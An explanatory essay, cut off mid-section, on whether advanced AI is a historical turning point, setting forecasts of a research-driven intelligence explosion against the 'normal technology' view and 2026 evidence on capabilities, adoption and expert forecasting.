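# Is AI a Turning Point for Humanity, and What Would Stewardship of It Require?

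## What it would mean for AI to be a turning point

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving theorems, writing software or holding a conversation. Many researchers, company leaders and public figures now say that advanced AI will be one of the decisive events in human history, and that somebody must therefore look after it with unusual care. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) open *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* with this remark, then try to work out what such comparisons mean. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in late 2026 against a "handover"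 of society to AI.

A turning point is an event that makes the long-run course of human affairs very different from what it would otherwise have been. It need not be quick. The shift to farming was a turning point, and it took thousands of years.

### AI, AGI and superintelligence

Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as skilled people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all those tasks.

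Researchers disagree about where to draw these lines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts the best-known definitions of AGI into three families, according to whether they emphasize learning in unfamiliar settings, reproducing human thinking across many tasks, or economic usefulness. Even definitions that look similar can differ greatly in how much they require. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical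 tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give dates for AGI that are many years apart.

Superintelligence has a similar problem, and Genewein and colleagues deal with it by setting a very high bar. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Such a system would rival an entire research field or a large corporation, which is a much higher standard than being smarter than any one person.

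In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, the order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. A film-recommendation engine meets that definition. An American official who talks about Super Intelligence may therefore mean only ordinary software, whereas researchers use "superintelligence", written as one word, for something that does not yet exist.

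Existing AI is already remarkable. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge works at Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), and found the proof with its model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-generated solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Outside mathematics, Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 project in which AI translated a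 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another in which it found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

Genewein and colleagues still do not count any of this as AGI. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. AI could be a turning point without that generality, because a technology can remake the world while being bad at most things. The steam engine did, though it could do little besides turn heat into motion.

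### Farming, industry and the bomb

Claims about AI rely on comparisons with the past, and the spread of farming gives a rough sense of scale. Farming began in south-west Asia about 11,500 years ago and reached Britain only about 6,000 years ago. The world held perhaps five million people at the start and something like 200 million by the year 1, though both numbers are educated guesses. They imply growth of about 0.04% a year, or one doubling every 1,800 years, which was too slow for anyone alive to notice. Yet by the year 1 people lived in cities, under states, with writing and taxes, and in numbers that hunting and gathering could not have fed.

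The Industrial Revolution started in Britain in the middle of the eighteenth century. British output per head grew by well under 1% a year during the first decades. But unlike earlier bursts of prosperity, this growth sustained itself and then accelerated, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, drawing on the work of economic historians. The world's population went from about one billion in 1800 to eight billion in 2022. Output per person rose more than tenfold over the same period, so total output rose more than eightyfold.

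An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, China became the fifth nuclear state in 1964, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers deal with each other by giving a handful of people the means to kill hundreds of millions in a day, though this change doesn't show up in the long-run trends of population or income.

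These cases are a reason not to picture the arrival of AGI as a single date on which everything changes. Genewein and colleagues think that picture could well be wrong even if progress is rapid, and that a series of upheavals may be more likely, as AI contributes to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. That would resemble industrialisation more than Hiroshima, though perhaps at a speed closer to Hiroshima's.

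### Where the idea comes from

The fear that machines might overtake their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that a machine that could think might think better than people do, and that humanity would then feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make. Good added a condition that later writers often omit, and that *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus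 and Skipper) quotes in full, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces a separate line of thought about history as a whole. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". Between those dates, the astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself and either learns restraint and reaches safety or perishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the two lines of thought in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which presents the control of such machines as "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity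 has ever faced".

Parfit's claim has been influential, but he gave almost no argument for it. MacAskill notes that Parfit only asserts it in print, while discussing other topics, and gives one supporting reason in one talk: once people have settled other planets, no single disaster can wipe them all out. Anyone who wants to test the claim first has to break it into parts.

### Four claims inside one

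"AI is a turning point" contains at least four claims: that the change is very large (**size**), that it is hard to undo (**permanence**), that people can steer it now (**leverage**), and that no other time matters as much (**uniqueness**). Any of these can be true while others are false.

How large a change is doesn't determine how long it lasts. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years, but the population had recovered about two centuries later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878, as an example of a small change that has lasted. Most people now think the keys are poorly arranged, but almost nobody expects the layout to be replaced.

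Permanent change also comes in a weaker and a stronger kind, and arguments about AI often shift from one to the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the weaker kind practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could reverse, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity is an example, since switching it off for good would now kill enormous numbers of people. But electricity did not determine who would govern, what people would value or what they would invent next. The stronger kind is lock-in, in which something like a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change, so that one period determines it for all later periods. An existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is also permanent in this stronger sense. Showing that the world will never return to what it was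 before AI establishes only the weaker kind, which almost every important invention has produced.

Leverage is the claim that people most often take for granted. MacAskill calls it "influentialness" and defines it as how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. Influentialness therefore depends on what people know. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but is in no position to know it. MacAskill calls this moment "pivotal" because everything afterwards depends on what the hunter-gatherer does, but it is not influential, because more food, time or helpers would not make the future any better in expectation when nobody knows what to do with them.

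A period can be decisive even when no one has a useful way to act. If AI is about to set the course of the next million years, and no one in 2026 can tell which research, laws or institutions would improve that course, then the present is pivotal but offers little leverage. It would then make sense to study the problem, or to leave resources to people who will understand it better.

Under MacAskill's definition, leverage depends on what someone could do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and who could have talked him out of politics but did not bother, would have had a great deal of leverage despite changing nothing. Leverage also differs between people living at the same time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic has no way to affect how companies train AI models, even if a few thousand engineers and officials elsewhere have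 great leverage this century.

Uniqueness is the most demanding of the four, because it compares the present with every other time, including all of the future. One example is the hinge of history claim, which says that people alive now have more leverage over the long-run future than almost anyone else ever will. MacAskill thinks this is probably false. But much of the practical case for care doesn't depend on uniqueness, because people in a dangerous period have reason to be careful even if a more dangerous one lies ahead.

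The four claims also support different conclusions. If the change is only large, societies need to adapt, as they did, messily, to electricity and the car. If it is also permanent, waiting to fix mistakes afterwards is a poor plan. Leverage gives particular people a reason to act at once. Uniqueness, if it held, would justify spending money on AI now rather than spending it on later generations' problems or saving it for those generations to use.

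### How to grade size

Size sounds like the easiest of the four to measure, and there are two well-known attempts. The forecaster Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale in the book *On the Edge*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes all ten of its levels in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and Level 4 an invention that somebody pays for. The upper levels carry the argument:

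- **Level 7** is one of the leading inventions of its decade, such as credit cards.
- **Level 8** is a candidate for technology of the century, such as the car, electricity or the internet.
- **Level 9** covers the most important inventions of all time. Silver puts fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and nuclear weapons in this group.
- **Level 10** is a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet. AI taking over humanity's dominant position on Earth would count.

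Silver's scale borrows from the earthquake scale, so each step up means ten times the impact and is about ten times as rare. People who think AI will be about as important as the internet and people who think it will open a new epoch are two levels apart, so the impacts they expect differ by a factor of a hundred. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even AGI may turn out to be what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. That would still be an 8 on Silver's scale, the level that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the most weight when asked in spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040.

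Mowshowitz finds the scale useful mainly because it shows what people disagree about. He says that most serious arguments that AI will turn out fine are really arguments that it will stay around Level 8, and do not address what would happen at Level 10. This is a fair point about many debates, but Mowshowitz is far from neutral. He considers a technology smarter than people an obvious 10 and has little patience with anyone who doubts it.

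The scale is a crude measure with no unit. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz objected, ran a poll comparing it with inventions from the 6s, and moved it down to a low 6 at best. If two informed people can differ by nearly a factor of ten over something that already exists, precise scores for AI in 2040 deserve little trust. The scale also mixes what a technology has done with what it might do. Silver concedes that nuclear weapons have had little obvious effect on daily life in a superpower, but he rates them a 9 for their expected value because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity.

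Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide "transformative AI" into three levels. Others had used the term loosely for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three levels require practically irreversible change, but they differ in how many parts of life the change affects (its breadth) and how far it departs from what came before (its extremity).

*Narrowly transformative* AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI would reach most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in economic productivity would be a clear sign of it. *Radically transformative* AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as farming and industrialisation did.

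They add that no single invention has clearly reached the top level. The Industrial Revolution came from a cluster of technologies, including steam, interacting with social conditions. AI may be a partial exception, since it is less a single device than a method that yields many technologies at once. Under their scheme, AI could also reach any of the levels without being humanlike. A collection of separate systems that together did most paid work would be enough for the top one.

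The two gradings rank nuclear weapons and electricity in opposite orders. Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9 and electricity an 8. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity one level above nuclear weapons, because it changed nearly everything while nuclear weapons changed one domain. Silver takes into account a catastrophe that has not happened, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade by the change so far. This difference matters for AI because much of the concern about it is about things that have not happened. Someone who grades AI by its record so far will score it differently from someone who grades it by its worst plausible outcome, even if they agree on all the facts.

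### Three past turning points, graded

The printing press is a useful comparison alongside farming and the bomb, because it took hold faster than farming but less suddenly than the bomb. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in more than 200 European towns. *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) credits the press with helping to drive the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution. The grades below are judgements, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

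| | Size | Permanence | Leverage | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Farming** | Very large. Silver: 9. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: top level | High. Foraging could not feed the populations that farming created | Very low. Nobody could foresee where it led | Weak. Several regions took up farming independently, and industry rivals it in size |
| **Printing press** | Large. Silver: 9. Fits Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | High for the spread of knowledge. It fixed no regime or creed | Modest. Rulers and churches could license or ban printers, but with little idea of the consequences | Weak. Writing came before it and electronic media after |
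| **Atomic bomb** | Contested. Silver: 9. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone: lowest level | High for the knowledge, lower for the arsenals. A large nuclear war might be permanent in the strong sense | High, for a small circle of scientists and officials | Arguable. It was the first plausible means of self-destruction, but the danger has not passed |
| **AI** | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The adoption of farming was as large a change as any, but the people involved had almost no leverage over it. Over thousands of years, millions of people took up farming. Each family that planted barley made a sensible choice about next year's food, and none could have foreseen that its choice would contribute to the rise of states and empires. Because people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, it would probably have happened whatever any one group did.

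The atomic bomb is almost the reverse case, because a few people understood quite early what they had. In June 1945, before the first test, a committee of project scientists under the physicist James Franck warned the American government that using the weapon would start an arms race. A year later the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and the race went ahead. These people had knowledge, access and a concrete plan, far more than any early farmer had, and they still failed. Historians still argue about whether the plan ever had a real chance, and how much leverage these people had depends on the answer.

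People who argue for special care with AI generally have in mind a change as large as farming, with something like the leverage of the bomb. None of the past cases in the table combines the two. The combination may still be possible, but an analogy with any one of these cases can support only part of the argument.

### Stewardship and accountability

Someone who has leverage over something that matters to others might owe them stewardship. Stewardship means looking after something valuable on behalf of other people, including people not yet born, and being accountable for how one does it. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance is a steward in this sense, and so is a government agency that keeps a forest for the public, but an owner who may use the thing up as they please is not.

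Accountability gives force to the duty to answer. It requires one party to explain its conduct to another that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. A company that publishes a long report on its safety work has explained itself, but it is not accountable for that work unless someone can judge the report inadequate and act on that judgment. A steward can be sincere and competent but entirely unaccountable, like a benevolent monarch. The people who depend on such a steward must rely on the steward's character, and on that of any successor.

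## How AI could speed up research and economic growth

The case for taking special care with AI depends first on how much AI could change. The most developed argument that the change could be very large concerns research. Over the long run, economies grow mainly because people invent better ways of doing things, and the rate of invention has always depended on how many inventors there are. If AI could do the inventors' thinking, the number of people available to do it would no longer limit invention.

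In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine history from 1925 onward happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

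In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, even if the technology keeps improving.

### From parity to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. Inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, grows about 2.5 times a year as companies buy more hardware. Developers also find ways to do the same work with less computation, which they estimate is a tenfold gain each year. This estimate is based partly on falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short chunks of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a faster and better model cost about $0.04. Together, these trends mean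 the number of AI workers of a given quality can grow 25-fold each year (2.5 × 10), while human research effort grows by about 4%.

This difference hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but it starts to matter at parity, when AI systems together can do about as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner. In the table, human effort in the parity year is set at 1, and AI effort grows from there at two different rates.

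| Years after parity | Human effort | AI effort, growing 25× a year | AI effort, growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 625 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 390,625 | 625 |
| 10 | 1.48 | about 95 trillion | about 9.8 million |

The last column is the authors' conservative scenario. They think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits bind, and this scenario assumes that developers have already used up that room by the time of parity. Efficiency then improves 2.5 times a year, and inference hardware doubles. Effort still rises about ten million-fold in a decade. (When they sum up the argument, the authors give the low end as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.)

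None of this requires AI to improve itself. The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described would speed progress further, through what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without needing new chips. The loop could also die out. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains keep shrinking, progress soon slows again. It accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row. Judging from past gains in several areas of software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at about even. They see plenty of room for improvement, because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person does to learn.

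### Why more effort buys fewer discoveries

A thousand times the research effort does not bring a thousand times the discoveries. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and they find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. They capture both effects in a standard equation from growth economics:

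*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent 0.75 represents duplicated work, which means a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. The exponent 2.4 represents how easy ideas get used up. Each doubling of *A* cuts the growth that a given effort produces by a factor of about five, and restoring the old pace would take around nine times the effort.

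When human effort grows 4% a year, the equation gives steady technological growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Achieving the same gain in ten years requires growth of 12.5% a year. Reaching that rate at once takes about 21.5 times the effort. Effort must then grow a further 40% a year to maintain the rate as the easy ideas run out, which multiplies it by about 29 by the end of the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by roughly 620, which is where the requirement of "600 or more" comes from. If effort instead climbs steadily, it has to double every year, reaching about a thousand times its initial level over the decade.

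That is far less than ten million. In the conservative scenario, the equation yields more than 300 years of progress in ten years, so its inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If the equation is right, a century of progress would fit into a decade even if research effort only doubled each year after parity.

### The inputs against 2026 figures

The hardware input has kept growing. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) has grown faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li compares that 4.6-fold rise with a 2.6-fold rise in raw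 computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests, which makes this gap possible.

The tenfold efficiency gain is less certain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task, and warned that the fastest falls were too recent to count on. Tenfold is near the cautious end of that range. But prices also fall for reasons other than efficiency, such as cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, so multiplying a price trend by a hardware trend may count some gains twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse put progress in training algorithms at about threefold a year. If efficiency rose threefold instead of tenfold, AI effort would grow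 7.5-fold a year, still more than in their conservative scenario.

The cost of using the best models may follow a different trend from the cost of using models of a fixed quality. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, improves models mainly by teaching them to reason at greater length, which makes every later use more expensive. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that the data behind Ord's estimate are limited.

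Paying customers also compete with research for the same chips. Jaime Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Even so, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, with the supply of high-bandwidth memory chips as the main constraint. The world has about ten million human researchers. If agents could do researchers' work, a hardware shortage would not keep them from matching that number for long.

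### When the slowest step sets the pace

The equation so far covers only the thinking in research, but researchers also have to grow cells, run colliders and wait to see whether patients recover. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 70 of them spent thinking and 30 on experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes 30 days. That is about 3.3 times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's thinking can shorten it. A project can run ten times as fast only if the steps that AI can't speed up take no more than a tenth of the project's current total time.

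The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this logic to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When having more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another, growth is limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, and automating most of the others adds little. Farm productivity, for example, rose enormously, but people wanted only so much food, so agriculture shrank to less than 1% of American output.

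MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with a second version of their equation, in which research effort equals *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. *C* is thinking, *P* is physical labour and equipment, and the 0.7 comes from labour's share of American spending on research and development. If *P* stays fixed and *C* grows 10,000-fold, research effort rises about 630-fold. In the 100-day project, thinking also makes up 70% of the total, but the same increase speeds the work up only 3.3 times. Both calculations fit the present 70% share, but they rest on different assumptions about how far extra thinking can replace missing experiments, and the share doesn't show which assumption is right. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is over how far this substitution can go, which has not been measured.

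MacAskill and Moorhouse concede more to the objection in a footnote. Researchers might run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. If progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteenfold. This exceeds the tenfold threshold, but they admit that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once they allow for the easy ideas running out.

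They mainly reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking available would also design each experiment with extreme care, reuse old data and replace many experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which in some ways matches millions of researcher-years of laboratory work.

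Examples like this are a good reason to expect more than a 3.3-fold speed-up. The point about averages is weaker, because a decade with a century's worth of theorems and software but only the usual progress in medicine, housing and energy would be very different from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The fast-moving fields might also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

The physical limits could loosen if AI helped to build capable robots. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of workers eventually held output back. Factories staffed by robots could build more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion, and they illustrate it with automated factories that can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years,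 growing by roughly 30% a year. This is the most speculative part of their case. They compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and when they wrote, the world made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year.

### Adoption as the speed limit

Institutions cause delays that laboratories can't remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

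Narayanan and Kapoor build a general theory from delays like this one. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns methods into products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and their diffusion through the economy as organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades partly because such AI has to learn from use in the real world. Electric motors likewise transformed factories only after owners reorganised the work around them.

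Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not mean its effects will be minor. They do not expect AI to stop improving, but in a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They have also repeatedly found that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the true bottleneck, often a regulation, remains. In law and science, rivals may use the time they save to outdo one another, with little benefit to anyone else.

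They give the same answer to the idea of an intelligence explosion. An AI that redesigned itself would become a better AI, but the obstacles are outside it, in hospitals, courts and companies. They acknowledge in a note to the same essay that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

By November 2026 they were putting more weight on how much AI could change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people neglect the bottlenecks if they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and neglect the technology if they treat today's professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials may hold up new cures more than drug discovery does, and then ask how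 regulators could make trials faster.

That question narrows the gap between the two camps. If people can reform a bottleneck, it delays growth rather than capping it, and a government that took the advice of Kapoor and colleagues would bring the fast scenario closer. The dispute is then partly a political one about how quickly voters, regulators and managers will choose to change rules that hold back more growth because of AI.

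### The evidence at the end of 2026

On the fast view, the earliest gains should come in mathematics, and they have. The clearest case is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in November 2026. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) had already described AI's growing role in mathematical papers generally. The proof shows that AI can contribute original thinking of the highest difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about the other 30 days of the imaginary project, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permit, and a computer can check the proof.

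AI research is a harder test because it needs experiments, though these run on computers. Researchers at OpenAI are using AI heavily. Luke Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026) estimates their usage from what it would cost at the company's public prices. This measures how much AI goes into the research but not what the research produces.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, with six days to work, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

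The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

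Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred approach to each question and knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped write the study, have a stake in the answer. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Bogaart and colleagues report that since the August study Claude Fable 5.2 has set a new record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their study remains direct evidence that AI had not reached parity by the summer of 2026, because research at parity includes choosing good questions and abandoning bad answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks with an easily checked answer, where AI has improved very fast.

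Both camps cite similar adoption figures but draw opposite conclusions from them. Anthropic (2025), which has a commercial interest because it sells AI, reported in its Economic Index that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. It added that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet around five. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Narayanan also starts from 40%, though of American adults, but points out that they used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, less than an ordinary year of technological progress in the growth equation above. Hours of use are the better guide to economic effects, because a person who tries a chatbot once a month counts as a user but barely changes what a firm produces.

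Productivity figures do not yet show whether AI will speed up economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, reported that AI had produced no visible effect on whole economies and that studies of single tasks had mixed results. Firms could be slow to put AI to use, or this could be the start of a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising and see the gains only later. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. Li and Bye put AI companies' spending on chips and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but this spending reflects what the companies expect to earn. Profits at the firms that buy AI would be a better test of whether it pays.

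The economic evidence as a whole fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present better than claims that the economy is already taking off. It is weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade, which they expect to start only after AI reaches parity with human researchers, and possibly a few years after that, since new ideas take time to become technology.

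### What would show each side wrong

Both views allow for several years of weak productivity figures, so such figures would not settle which is right. Testing two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions would be more informative. The two researchers predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead for AI over professional forecasting teams would count against the first prediction.

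The evidence would be stronger if agents began to pass the test that Kirgis and colleagues devised, across many papers and with reviewers who have no stake in the result. AI would then be close to matching human researchers in AI research, and the main question would be whether the rest of the economy could keep up. The normal-technology view would be very hard to defend if AI's share of working hours rose from a few percent to a third within three years, or if new drugs started to reach patients in a fraction of the usual time.

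MacAskill and Moorhouse would be wrong if technology still advanced at its old pace five or ten years after AI reached parity. AI research offers an earlier test. If OpenAI's researchers kept doubling their use of agents every month for a year, that use would rise about 4,000-fold, and AI algorithms should then improve much faster than before. If they did not, bottlenecks would be holding back even a field with no patients and little regulation, and a century of progress in a decade would look unlikely in other fields.

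## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Most of those tests are years from a result, and governments and companies have to make plans before then. They can ask experts what they expect, but few expert opinions include the dates and numbers needed to check them later. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to collect forecasts that include both.

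### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and 20 of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics.

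Panelists receive a new survey of five or six questions roughly every month. For a yes-or-no event, they give a probability. For a quantity, such as AI's score on a mathematics test in 2030, they usually give a lower figure, a median and an upper figure. They think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below the lower figure, a 50% chance of falling below the median, and a 25% chance of exceeding the upper figure. They also write out their reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

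Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes. The prizes depend on proper scoring rules, formulas under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores a much worse 0.81. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so Murphy and colleagues plan to find out whether people who do well on short-term questions hold distinctive views about the long term.

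### How large a change the panel expects

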